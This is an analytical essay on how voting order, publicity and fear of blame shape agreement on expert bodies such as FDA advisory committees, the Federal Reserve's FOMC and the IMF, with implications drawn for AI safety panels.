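Newham and Midjord collected 10,466 votes on 813 yes-or-no questions from meetings between 1996 and 2014. Members were unanimous on 48 per cent of the questions when they voted in turn and on 29 per cent when they voted at once. After allowing for differences between drugs and between members, Newham and Midjord found that members were 6 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the person before them when they voted in turn than when they voted at once. For simultaneous votes, "the person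 before" means whoever announced their vote just before, when it was too late to copy it.

These figures do not prove that anyone copied. The questions before 2007 may have been easier, and experts agree on easy questions whether they vote in turn or all at once. Newham and Midjord therefore built a structural model, a statistical model that uses assumptions about how people choose to estimate their beliefs and motives from their recorded choices. It can then simulate what they would do under other rules.

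### How the model arrives at 9 per cent

In the model, every question has a right answer. Before the vote, all members share an estimate of the probability that the answer is "yes", based on the trial results and the discussion. Each member also has a weak or strong private signal, such as an impression from her own clinical experience. She adjusts the shared estimate to account for this signal and votes yes if the result exceeds her personal standard of proof.

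Newham and Midjord estimated that 48 per cent of members treat earlier votes as further evidence while the rest ignore them, that private signals are wrong 20 per cent of the time, and that the average standard of proof is 58 per cent. These are the values that make the recorded votes most likely.

These estimates depend on the simultaneous votes because, when nobody can copy, the amount of disagreement shows how accurate members' own judgments are. If members agree more on similar questions when they vote in turn, the influence of earlier votes is a likely reason. The order of votes also helps the estimates, since a member who votes no after a long run of yes votes probably ignores her predecessors.

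Suppose a drug seems equally likely to deserve a yes or a no, and the first member votes yes. With the average estimates, she is 5.2 times as likely to vote yes when yes is the right answer as when it is not, so her vote raises the probability that yes is right from 50 to 84 per cent. The second member's own evidence favours no by three to one. On that evidence alone, she would put the probability at 25 per cent and vote no. If she takes the first vote into account, she puts it at 64 per cent, above her 58 per cent standard for voting yes, and votes yes. Had her evidence favoured no by four to one, she would have put it at 57 per cent and voted no.

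Many members can therefore be open to influence while few change their votes. Newham and Midjord used their estimates to simulate a committee of 13 voting on 1,000 questions, both one after another and simultaneously. They gave each member the same private signal under both procedures and counted the votes that differed. When the two answers were equally likely at the start, members who considered earlier votes changed their own 18 per cent of the time. These members made up about half of the committee, so about 9 per cent of all votes changed. That is roughly one vote per question, but these changes raised the share of unanimous results from 9 to 25 per cent.

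The estimates depend on how the model treats the starting probability. When Newham and Midjord let it differ from meeting to meeting, the share of members who took account of earlier votes fell from 48 to 32 per cent, and the 9 per cent would presumably have fallen too. One former member they interviewed recalled making up her mind before the voting started. Another thought there had been a 10 per cent chance that he would change his vote after hearing the others, but he was as likely to move away from the group as towards it.

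### Newcomers and regular members

According to the model, 55 per cent of temporary members took earlier votes into account, compared with 38 per cent of regular members. People attending their first meeting were also about 3 percentage points more likely to side with the majority so far when members voted in turn.

This resembles the caution of young fund managers and inexperienced stock analysts, and Newham and Midjord mention career concerns as a possible explanation. A temporary member may hope to be invited back, or may not yet have a reputation that would survive being wrong alone. But she may also defer because regular members are better at evaluating applications, or because people conform more readily among strangers.

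Temporary members seem to have conformed more than regular members only when they could hear other people's votes. When members voted in turn, regular members were about 4 points less likely than temporary ones to side with the majority of those who announced their votes before them. When everyone voted at once, regular members were 3 points more likely to do so. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, found no link between temporary status and dissent in 49 device meetings held after those panels had adopted simultaneous voting.

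### Broader discussion as a rival explanation

Newham and Midjord assume that the voting procedure did not affect the discussion before the vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a later article in *Management Science*, gives reason to doubt this. It covers 1,091 questions from 563 meetings on drugs and devices between 1999 and 2016. After adjusting for differences in products, questions and membership, the researchers estimate that the chance of a unanimous vote fell from 44.5 to 32.1 per cent after members stopped voting one after another.

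The researchers suspected that members who expected to hear their colleagues' votes had less reason to question those colleagues beforehand. They measured the breadth of each discussion using software that represents words as points in a 100-dimensional space, with similar words close together, and calculated how widely each meeting's words were scattered. After 2007, the words were more widely scattered, members spoke for more equal lengths of time, and they directed more of their questions to one another. The researchers estimated that broader discussion accounted for 52.5 per cent of the fall in unanimity.

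If discussions were narrower before 2007, members would have voted on more similar information and agreed more often without copying anyone. Newham and Midjord's model could count some of this agreement from common evidence as herding, so their 9 per cent estimate may be too high.

The 52.5 per cent figure is also uncertain. The discussion changed only slightly, with variance rising by about 3 per cent in the average dimension and falling a little in the five dimensions where words varied most. Something else, such as a run of harder cases, could also have both broadened the discussion and divided the vote. The rest of the fall was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the estimate for it was almost as large as the one for discussion, so copying could still account for much of the fall.

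### Withdrawals and warnings

More disagreement is useful only if it leads to better advice. The researchers traced 215 drugs that committees had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted how many later left the market because of safety or effectiveness problems, and how many received a boxed warning, the most serious warning the FDA requires on a label.

| | Members voted in turn | Members voted at once |
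|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug approved without a boxed warning later received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Drug approved with a boxed warning later received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

All three rates fell, but there had been less time for safety problems to emerge with the drugs approved later. When the researchers adjusted for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. The adjusted rate of withdrawals was about 75 per cent lower, but there were only 11 withdrawals in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The adjusted rate of stronger warnings was higher after the change, but not significantly.

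Every drug in the table that ran into problems is a missed danger. The researchers could not count false alarms, because a drug that the FDA rejects rarely reaches patients. But greater strictness does not seem to explain the fall in errors, since the committees recommended 67 per cent of drugs before the change and 72 per cent after it.

### The missing control group

All this evidence compares votes before and after the change. The researchers state that every committee stopped voting in turn on 1 August 2007, so there was no unchanged committee to compare them with. That year Congress also limited the number of members with financial conflicts of interest. In Newham and Midjord's data, the share of votes cast by such members fell from 24 to 1 per cent, while the share cast by temporary members rose from 25 to 41 per cent. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, a study of the drug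 committees, found that the law caused a sharp drop in members' average expertise. Less expert members might disagree more often, even if members had never copied each other's votes.

The Management Science researchers adjusted for conflicts and changes in membership. Their results were similar when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change, and when they compared meetings under the same chair. These checks guard well against slow trends, but a narrower window cannot separate the effect of the voting procedure from the effects of other changes made in the same year.

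Medical device panels that had not yet switched may serve as a control group for the drug committees. Gibbs and Gibbs (2019) report in *PMA Advisory Panels* that device panels kept voting in turn until 2010, and Citeline's trade press article *Stand Up and Be Counted* also suggested that not every committee had adopted the new procedure. If device panels did switch later, the Management Science article put some of their meetings in the wrong group, which would probably make the effect of the new procedure look smaller than it was.

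Results from the device panels do not confirm those for drugs, however. Gibbs and Gibbs compared 37 hearings before the 2010 change with 52 after it and found that members agreed more when they voted simultaneously. If members had been herding, agreement should have fallen, but the cases had changed too. The FDA eventually approved 26 of the 37 earlier devices and 48 of the 52 later ones, so it was probably sending the panels stronger applications, which are easier to agree on. It had also replaced a single question about approval with three, on safety, effectiveness, and the balance of benefit and risk. Similar changes could bias a before-and-after comparison of drug committees in either direction.

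### Late speakers in the minority

Broniatowski and Magee (2013), in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, studied meetings between 1997 and 2005 in which the panel that reviews devices for the heart and circulation was divided. Members whose seats gave them a later turn to speak were significantly more likely to be in the minority. This is the opposite of what we would expect if members simply followed those who spoke before them.

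The same was true in meetings where the panel voted at once and late speakers could not know how anyone else had voted. The order of discussion therefore seems to matter even when members vote simultaneously. An early speaker may shape what her colleagues see as the main issue, so that a majority forms around her view before the last members have spoken. RAPS (2013), a professional society for regulatory specialists, quoted Broniatowski as saying that someone has to speak first and will probably have some influence.

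Late speakers might also have exaggerated their disagreement to be noticed, as anti-herding models predict. But Broniatowski and Magee's result comes from a single panel, and they left out unanimous votes, where herding would have been most complete. In the drug committees, Newham and Midjord found weak evidence of the opposite pattern, that members who voted later in a sequence were more likely to repeat the previous vote.

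The explanation that each vote influences the next is therefore incomplete. On an AI safety panel, a secret or simultaneous vote might achieve little if the same respected member always opened the discussion.

### What would reveal a reputational motive

Newham and Midjord assume that members want only to vote for the right answer, so the 9 per cent is not evidence that anyone copied to protect a reputation. In their model, a member may mind a wrong yes more than a wrong no, but being wrong alone is no worse for her than being wrong with others. They describe the herding they measure as informational, meaning that members copy because they treat earlier votes as evidence, but this is an assumption of the model. If some members copied their colleagues to share the blame, the model would count them as informational herders too. Newham and Midjord suggest testing for career concerns in future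 work.

Other assumptions give a very different picture of the same committees. Canen and Iaryczower, who studied meetings from 2007 to 2020, assume that members have no private information. In their model, members learn together from the answers to public questions and vote differently because they have different preferences or started with different beliefs. They could not herd in Newham and Midjord's sense because they have no private signal to suppress. Both models can be fitted to the voting records, which is a reason not to treat either set of estimates as a direct measurement of motives.

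Members' caution is equally hard to interpret, because different motives could produce the same votes. A standard of proof of 58 per cent means that the average member treats a wrong yes as about 1.4 times as bad as a wrong no. She may care more about patients harmed by a bad drug than about those who would miss a good one, or she may expect more blame for recommending a dangerous drug than for rejecting a good one.

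Members were about 6 percentage points more likely to vote yes when they voted in turn, even after Newham and Midjord adjusted for differences between drugs. This is weak evidence against blame avoidance. Members who feared blame should have copied a no more readily than a yes, since a lone yes for a drug that later kills people is the hardest vote to defend. But the earlier drugs, which members voted on in turn, may have been better in ways that the adjustment missed. Patients who want a drug may also attend the meeting, and members may find it harder to disappoint them when each has to vote alone.

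Some evidence from members with financial conflicts points the other way. In the model, they were 16 points more likely than other members to take earlier votes into account. An expert with known ties to drug companies has a reason to avoid being the only one supporting a drug. However, when Newham and Midjord directly measured how often members sided with the majority so far, voting in turn made no more difference to conflicted members than to others.

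Some meetings attract reporters and investors, and others hardly anyone. Comparing them would better test whether members follow their colleagues to protect their reputations, because only a member with that motive has more reason to follow when reporters are present. Famous drugs may unite or divide experts for other reasons, so a researcher would need to check whether publicity increased agreement more when members voted in turn than when they voted at the same time. The Management Science researchers used internet searches and newspaper articles to check that public interest in the committees had not changed over time. Similar data could measure the publicity each meeting received.

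This test would still miss some effects of reputation. Students on the Zurich panels stuck to weak evidence to avoid seeming unsure. If some drug advisers did the same while others copied their colleagues, the two effects could cancel out in the totals.

A confidential ballot after the public vote would distinguish members' motives more directly. A member who had learned from her colleagues would give the same answer in private, but one who had only wanted to vote with them might not. The transcripts contain no such ballots, but an AI safety panel could easily add one, provided its members trusted that their answers would stay secret.

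## What happened when central bankers' debates became public

Until 1993, the officials who set US interest rates believed their meetings were private. That year they learned that a written record existed and that the public would eventually read it. Many more people could now judge what each member said, but the committee's economic evidence was the same. This natural experiment therefore gives more direct evidence about the effect of reputation than the change in the drug committees' voting order, where researchers had no confidential opinions to compare with the advisers' public votes.

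### The committee and its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) is part of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and meets about eight times a year. Seven of its 19 members are governors, whom the US president appoints to 14-year terms with the Senate's approval. The other 12 are presidents of regional Reserve Banks, whom the banks' boards choose for renewable five-year terms. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any meeting: the governors, the president of the New York bank and four of the other regional presidents in rotation.

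Alan Greenspan chaired the committee from 1987 to 2006. In his meetings, members first described the state of the economy, a part they had spent weeks preparing for. Greenspan then proposed an interest rate, the others responded, and the committee voted.

The Federal Reserve had taped these meetings since the 1970s to help its staff write the minutes. Members thought nothing remained of the tapes, but before recording over them, staff typed a nearly complete transcript and filed a copy. Most members learned this during a conference call on 15 October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", as Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) recount in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*. But the committee soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year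 delay, and in 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

The transcripts revealed disagreement that did not appear in the votes. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) found that between 1989 and 1997, voting members objected aloud to Greenspan's proposed rate 11.8 per cent of the time, and to his proposed "bias", a statement about the likely direction of future changes, 19.1 per cent of the time. The official rate of dissent was only 7.5 per cent. *Agree to Disagree* (Tsang and Yang, 2023) used language-processing software on the transcripts and also found that hidden dissent was common.

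This gap between spoken and official dissent could reflect reputational herding, but it could also have innocent explanations. A member might have thought a small objection did not merit a formal dissent, or Greenspan might have persuaded her before the vote. She might also have wanted to protect the Federal Reserve's reputation rather than her own.

### Less disagreement with the chairman

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compared what members said before and after they knew about the transcripts, using 72 meetings held between 1989 and 1997. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan's proposal, even after adjusting for economic conditions and inflation forecasts. A 2004 working-paper version reported the same change in opinions about the bias.

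Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, repeated the comparison with meetings from 1970 to 2008. They counted a member as disagreeing if she recommended an interest rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chair's proposal. Governors disagreed 29 per cent of the time under secrecy. Once debates were public, that figure was almost 10 percentage points lower, after adjustment for the economy and members' backgrounds, though the data are compatible with a fall of anything from almost zero to about 19 points. Disagreement among regional presidents fell by only 2 to 4 points.

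Greenspan heard every objection before and after 1993, so fear of annoying him does not easily explain the change, although a published objection might have embarrassed him more. Informational herding does not explain it well either, because members had always heard his proposal before giving their own views and could learn from it. But they may have come to trust his judgment more as his record grew.

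Formal votes help test the reputational explanation because they were public throughout. If growing trust in Greenspan or a calmer economy had caused the fall in spoken disagreement, dissenting votes should have become rarer too. Meade and Stasavage found that publishing the transcripts had no effect on votes, and that members became less likely to object aloud and then vote in favour. Both results support the reputational explanation, but dissenting votes were so rare that a further fall would have been hard to detect.

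Members may also have voiced some disagreements outside the meetings. Laurence Meyer, a former governor whom Hansen and colleagues quote, recalled that Greenspan would visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Regional presidents worked in other cities and had fewer such conversations. Since spoken disagreement fell most among governors, some of it may have moved to Greenspan's visits. In that case, the published debate became less candid, but the committee lost less information than it would appear from the transcripts.

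### More preparation and fewer objections from newcomers

A comparison of the whole committee before and after 1993 also reflects everything else that changed in those years. The Clinton administration appointed more academic economists as governors, and the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with different amounts of experience at the same meetings, assuming that less experienced members had stronger career concerns.

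A newcomer's reputation, like a young fund manager's, depends heavily on each new piece of evidence. Suppose that one year's performance is as uncertain a guide to ability as observers' initial guess. The newcomer's first year then gets half the weight in their revised opinion, while for someone with 20 years on record, the next year gets one twenty-second, or less than 5 per cent. Lawrence Roos, a former regional president, said that a "young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" would moderate his opposition to the governors.

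Hansen and colleagues followed the 19 members who were in office in late 1993 over eight years, and measured experience as years spent anywhere in the Federal Reserve. Their software sorted the words in the transcripts into 40 topics, such as inflation or trade, and estimated how much of each member's speech belonged to each topic. Using Meade's record of spoken objections, they identified the topics that members tended to raise when they disagreed with Greenspan. They could then use what a member talked about to estimate how likely she was to be disagreeing.

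The table shows how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed after 1993 than that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience. Each figure is a percentage of the committee's average before the change.

| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of the interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Share of speech on data topics | +24% | +6% (not significant) |
| Separate statements | −6% (not significant) | −34% |
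| Questions asked | −3% (not significant) | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not disagreeing | not measured | +3.5% |

In the discussion of the economy, newcomers cited more data and raised topics that their colleagues did not, which Hansen and colleagues interpret as a sign of more thorough preparation. The discussion of the interest rate was harder to prepare for because members had to respond to Greenspan. In that discussion, newcomers spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and used less language associated with dissent.

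The evidence that newcomers conformed is weaker than the evidence that they withdrew from the debate. Their estimated chance of disagreeing fell by only about 3 percentage points relative to experienced members. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the software used 70 topics. It was also not significant, though in the same direction, when Hansen and colleagues used the record of spoken objections.

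The increase in newcomers' use of numbers also calls for caution. As a check, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy again appeared to rise by 48 per cent, though the estimate was too imprecise to be significant. The evidence from the data topics is more convincing, because newcomers' use of them fell in this check and rose in the original analysis. Even so, a member who wants to look well prepared can read out more figures without understanding the economy any better.

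### The influence score

Hansen and colleagues tested whether newcomers contributed more or less on balance by measuring how much other members later took up the newcomers' topics. They reasoned that others would take up a member's topics more if her statements had become more informative, and less if she was mostly hiding what she thought.

To calculate the score, they first measured how closely each member's topics in the discussion of the economy matched each other member's topics in the later discussion of the interest rate. They then gave more weight to matches with influential colleagues, much as Google's PageRank method gives more weight to links from important web pages. If Greenspan's score is five times a newcomer's, a match of the same strength with his later remarks counts five times as much. For a second version of the score, they compared what a member said about interest rates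 at one meeting with what others said about rates at the next.

After 1993, newcomers' influence on the committee rose relative to that of experienced members, by 2 to 7 per cent within meetings and 1 to 6 per cent from one meeting to the next, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 per cent. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity, but add that this does not prove that interest-rate decisions improved.

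Some of the increase in newcomers' measured influence between meetings could have come from newcomers copying Greenspan. He spoke first about the interest rate, so if a newcomer repeated his topics and he returned to them at the next meeting, the newcomer would appear to have influenced him. The score within meetings is less affected by this problem because it starts from the discussion of the economy, in which Greenspan said little and newcomers had become less like their colleagues. But within meetings, only one of the three measures shows a rise in newcomers' influence on Greenspan, and that result is only marginally significant. The claim that the benefits matched the harm is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

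### How hiding a bias can improve a decision

Iaryczower and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about career concerns, for a different reason. They built a structural model of the committee and fitted it to 5,570 recommendations by 102 members. In their model, the economy is either in a boom, when a high interest rate is right, or in a recession, when a low one is. About half of the members are experts, who always know which state the economy is in and recommend accordingly. The others have imperfect evidence, may lean towards high or low rates, and want the public to think they are experts.

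A simple example shows how this wish can help. Suppose a member's evidence puts the probability of a boom at 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent, each equally often. She worries about inflation, so she recommends a high rate whenever a boom is more than 30 per cent likely, whereas a neutral member would do so only above 50 per cent.

| | Right in a boom | Right in a recession | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
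| Member who leans towards high rates | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Neutral member | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The public knows which way she leans. An expert would recommend a high rate half the time, and she does so three-quarters of the time. If people have no other information, recommending a high rate lowers their estimate of the probability that she is an expert from 50 to 40 per cent, and recommending a low rate raises it to 67 per cent. When her evidence puts the probability of a boom at 40 per cent, she can therefore improve her reputation by going against her leaning. If she adopts the neutral rule, either recommendation leaves her reputation at 50 per cent, so she has no reason to go further against her leaning.

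In the model, the public sees only the committee's decision when debates are secret. A single member seldom changes that decision, so she has little reason to hide her leaning. Iaryczower and colleagues used the difference between secret and public debates to separate leanings from career concerns. A member's leaning affects her recommendations under both sets of rules, but her wish to look expert affects them much more when people can read what she said.

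According to the model's estimates, governors typically leaned towards low rates and regional presidents towards high ones, and both moved towards the middle once debates were public. Career concerns led members to make more mistakes in booms and fewer in recessions, and moderately raised their overall chance of making a correct recommendation. The model also predicts that members would have been right more often with public debates than with secret ones throughout 1970 to 2008.

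Iaryczower and colleagues also calculated "strategic conformity", which is how much more often a member agrees with the chair than she would if nobody cared about reputation. It was close to zero while debates were secret. Once they were public, it rose for governors and fell for regional presidents. The gap between the two groups widened by about 4 percentage points on average, though in a tenth of meetings publication made presidents conform more than governors.

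The presidents seem to have had a different, local audience in mind. After 1993, their recommendations followed unemployment in their own regions much more closely. The chair usually wanted a lower interest rate than the presidents did. A typical president had a 29 per cent chance of disagreeing with the chair when regional unemployment was 3 points below the national rate, and zero chance when it was more than 3 points above. When the debates were secret, regional unemployment made no clear difference. Presidents may have wanted to look competent to people who judged the economy by local conditions, or to please local banks and businesses, which would be closer to political pressure.

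### The assumptions behind the benefit

The improvement depends on how the public weighs the two kinds of mistake. Iaryczower and colleagues treat them as equally bad. In the example, the neutral rule is better only if choosing a low rate in a boom is less than one and a half times as harmful as choosing a high rate in a recession. If it is more harmful than that, the member who worried about inflation was right to, and her concern for reputation made her recommendations worse.

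The public must also believe that experts are neutral. If people expected an able central banker to be tough on inflation, members would exaggerate their toughness to look able. The benefit also requires the public to know each member's leaning. Disclosure has nearly the opposite effect in Lukyanov and Salakhov's model, where publishing an expert's ties to a developer gives her an excuse for a mistake and so weakens her reason to be candid.

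More seriously, nobody knows for certain which interest rate was right. The model estimates it from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations. If almost the whole committee made the same mistake, for example because the same evidence misled them all, the model would probably count the mistake as correct. The economist Gorodnichenko found that members disagreed mainly because they held different beliefs about how interest rates affect the economy, not because they disputed the data. The model could treat an unusual but correct belief of this kind as a bias.

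The model also assumes that members choose without learning from one another, so it leaves out informational herding on the chair's proposal. It also leaves out the possibility that publication makes members work harder, which is the main benefit in the study by Hansen and colleagues. The model still predicts individual recommendations correctly 69 per cent of the time and fits the data much better than a version without career concerns. This is good evidence that something changed members' incentives, but weaker evidence that the change improved interest-rate decisions.

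### Where the three studies agree and conflict

All three studies found that members behaved differently once outsiders could read their debates, and attributed at least part of the change to career concerns. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that newcomers valued their reputations more than experienced members did, which supports Hansen and colleagues' comparison of the two groups.

The two studies differ on which officials cared most about their reputations. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor valued reputation more than the typical regional president. Hansen and colleagues found that their results became stronger when they left the governors out, and suggest that presidents respond more to career concerns because their own boards also judge them. The studies measure different things, since a member can speak more cautiously without changing the rate she recommends,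 but they can't both reliably show which officials are most sensitive to an audience.

The studies also differ on whether regional presidents conformed. In the simple comparison, spoken disagreement fell slightly among both presidents and governors. In the structural model, publication made presidents less likely to conform for strategic reasons. Changes in the economy could explain this difference, because the simple comparison adjusts for them only imperfectly.

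The most important disagreement is over why members objected less after 1993. Meade and Stasavage feared that members were withholding useful criticism and that Greenspan's views came to dominate policy as a result. In the model, a governor may instead have dropped an objection that came from her own bias. She would then agree with the chair more often without copying him, and the committee would lose nothing of value. The transcripts do not show what members believed after 1993, so the change is stronger evidence that an audience affects what officials say than that officials repeat a verdict they think is wrong.

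### Publishing the debates of a safety panel

On a safety panel, the member with the "bias" might be the one who worries most about missed dangers. In the earlier example, if a missed danger is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, the public is better off when she follows her own standard. Public debate could then make her advice worse by making her more moderate. Before applying the result to such a panel, someone would have to decide how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

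UT Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in the interest rate passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. A member who holds back an objection may therefore have little effect on the decision. But on an AI safety panel where each vote counts equally, one member's silence could decide whether a dangerous system reaches the public.

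Central bankers' remarks also stayed private for five years. A safety panel that published its debates at once would expose its members to criticism from developers, investors and politicians, so they would probably become more guarded than the central bankers did. A delay would reduce that pressure, but the reasons behind a warning might come out too late to be useful.

One compromise is to publish members' prepared statements and keep their open debate private. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee debates freely on its first day and reads out prepared statements on its second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. Hansen and colleagues favour this arrangement because it rewards preparation without discouraging debate. A safety panel could similarly publish each member's written assessment and keep its discussion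 confidential. But members might then mislead one another in private, as some did in Fehrler and Hughes's experiment when observers could see their votes but not their discussion.

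## Surveys and archives on blame avoidance in public bodies

Drug advisers and central bankers state their opinions under their own names, but most safety verdicts come from an agency, where a tester writes a draft, managers revise it, and a director or minister approves it. To find out why an agency agreed with others, researchers have to question its staff or read its files. They have found many officials who protect themselves from blame, but few clear cases of officials doing so by repeating a verdict they believe is wrong.

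### Why officials fear blame more than they value credit

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Suppose 60 people gain from a decision and 40 lose, each by the same amount. If one in ten winners rewards the politician at the next election and one in five losers punishes him, he gains six votes and loses eight, so he will avoid the decision even though it does more good than harm.

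Civil servants do not face voters, but their ministers do, and a minister in trouble can pass the blame down to them. Negativity bias makes officials fear mistakes, but it does not predict that they will copy one another unless people also forgive shared mistakes more easily than individual ones.

One of the strategies on Weaver's list, "jumping on the bandwagon", involves following others. A politician who expects blame abandons his position and joins the popular side. But he is following public opinion, which may be quite different from expert opinion.

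*The Blame Game* (Hood, 2011) divides blame avoidance into three types. Officials use presentational strategies to change how the public sees an event, for example by making excuses or drawing attention to something else. They use agency strategies to change who is responsible, usually by delegating. They use policy strategies to change how they work, so that their decisions are easier to defend.

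Following others belongs to the third type, policy strategies. Hood called one of these "herding", but he meant something broader than economists do. In his sense, officials make decisions as a group so that nobody can single out one of them afterwards. They may never have held a different opinion, and there may be no earlier verdict to copy. Another policy strategy, "protocolisation", replaces personal judgment with fixed rules, and an official who follows the rules can defend her decision without her colleagues' support.

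### Self-protection in a police force

Farrow (2024), in *Processes of risk and blame in a police organisation*, looked for Hood's blame-avoidance strategies by observing and interviewing staff in a British police force. She easily found protocolisation. For instance, the force's domestic violence policy required officers to visit at least three houses on each side of the address.

Farrow's examples of herding are less convincing. In one, officers wanted to remove a man from a pub but did not know whether his bail conditions allowed it. A colleague came to help and radioed her sergeant, who did not know either. Farrow sees such consultations as a way to share potential blame. But the officers also needed the information, so someone who cared only about getting the decision right would also have radioed the sergeant.

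Fear of blame could also make staff disagree with one another. A man rang the police because his ten-year-old son had broken a television, and the call handler heard a woman in the background ask what it takes before a parent snaps. The handler asked for officers to go to the house immediately. A deputy supervisor listened to the recording, heard no threat and told her not to worry. The handler had the sound enhanced, took it to a more senior supervisor, who agreed with her, and recorded each step. Social services saw no risk to the child, but the officers who went there decided to remove him.

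The handler was worried about the child, but she also told Farrow that without the written record she could not have proved she had raised the problem. If she had cared only about blame, she could have relied on the deputy supervisor's assurance, but she seems to have feared that it would not protect her if the child died. When the possible harm is severe enough and the evidence is on tape, dissent may be the safest choice for an official's career.

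Staff may also have overestimated the danger to themselves. A representative of the Police Federation, the rank-and-file officers' association, told recruits that a misconduct hearing ended in "not guilty or lose your job", although the panel could also give a written warning. Another trainer advised them to "basically just cover your arse". People who hear such things from their first weeks may become defensive even if the organisation seldom punishes anyone.

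### How often managers make defensive decisions

Farrow's observations cannot show how common self-protection is. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They defined a defensive decision as one in which a manager chooses what protects them over what is best for the organisation. They asked each manager how many of their ten most important decisions in the past 12 months "had a defensive component".

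The average answer was 2.5. Four-fifths of the managers reported at least one defensive decision, and 17 per cent said at least half of their decisions had been defensive. Defensive decisions appeared at all six levels of the hierarchy.

Artinger and colleagues consider these figures conservative, because people tend to under-report behaviour that embarrasses them. Managers also passed the invitation to their subordinates, and those who expected bad results may not have forwarded it. The researchers estimate that the invitation reached 1,500 to 2,700 of about 20,000 managers, which implies a response rate of 35 to 63 per cent.

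But the wording of the question could have raised the figures. It began with a statement that defensive decisions were frequent in organisations, which made them easier to admit to. A "defensive component" is also a weaker condition than choosing the worse option. Some managers may have misunderstood the idea, since 88 of the 386 who gave an example described something other than a defensive decision.

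The relevant examples suggest that managers were mostly worried about people they worked with. About 35 per cent concerned conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19 per cent concerned pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior employee whom he expected to do serious damage, to avoid a confrontation, and part of his team's service then stalled for 16 months. Another hired an internal candidate under pressure from her superiors, though she thought an outsider would do the job better. No manager in the examples the article quotes repeated another expert's judgment.

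Politicians seem to have mattered less than managers believed. Managers mentioned politics in 14 per cent of their general explanations but only 9 per cent of their examples. Elected local politicians directly influenced the work of a third of the managers, who reported about as many defensive decisions as the rest. Artinger and colleagues suggest that some managers may have used politics as a scapegoat.

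The best predictor of defensive decisions was how a manager's team treated mistakes. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their teams looked for the cause of an error instead of a culprit, and if staff felt able to speak up. The correlation was −0.31, so the team's approach to mistakes accounts for about a tenth of the variation between managers. The same people answered both sets of questions, so an unhappy manager may have described both his team and his decisions negatively.

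The article is inconsistent about the effect of experience, an important factor in the studies of analysts and central bankers. According to the text, defensive decisions became rarer with experience and more common with age, but the regression coefficients have the opposite signs. The survey therefore cannot show whether junior officials are more defensive.

A sense of duty may not do much to keep officials from deciding defensively. Schäfer, Hirsch and Nitzl (2022), in *The effects of public service motivation*, surveyed 144 German public financial managers and found no significant direct link between their motivation to serve the public and how defensively they decided. With so few managers, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

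### Economists who kept quiet before the financial crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is closer to an AI oversight body than a police force or a city administration is, because it reviews its member countries' economies and publishes its judgment of their risks. In 2007 its staff called Iceland's medium-term prospects "enviable", and a year later Iceland's three largest banks collapsed.

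The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office investigated why the IMF had given so little warning of the financial crisis. The office reports to the IMF's executive board and is independent of IMF management. Its evaluators read documents from 2004 to 2007, surveyed staff economists and interviewed current and former staff, board members and national officials. They published the results in 2011 as *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*.

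Many IMF staff worried about the consequences of contradicting their supervisors, the IMF's management or the governments they were assessing. Several senior staff members felt that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Staff also noticed that assessments in line with the prevailing view brought no penalty even if they proved wrong, which is the weaker half of Keynes's remark.

The survey is among the most direct testimony about career concerns in any public body, but it was taken after the crisis, when economists who had missed the danger had a reason to say they had seen it and been afraid to speak. Because it was confidential, respondents had no reason to try to impress others, but they could still have wanted to think well of themselves. Memos from before 2007 containing staff warnings that superiors later removed would be stronger evidence.

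The evaluators gave other explanations besides career concerns. IMF economists had similar training and relied on similar models, which is a form of common evidence. They also deferred to the central banks of rich countries, which had more data on their own banks and many excellent economists. This deference looks like informational herding. The evaluators thought political pressure might have had some effect too. All four explanations of agreement appear in this one investigation, but the evaluators could not say how much each contributed.

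In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, dissented in public, telling a conference of central bankers that changes in finance might have made the world riskier. He argued in part that investment managers had an incentive to herd, because a manager who buys what his peers buy will not do worse than they do. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the basic premise of Rajan's paper misguided. The warning had little influence on the IMF's assessments.

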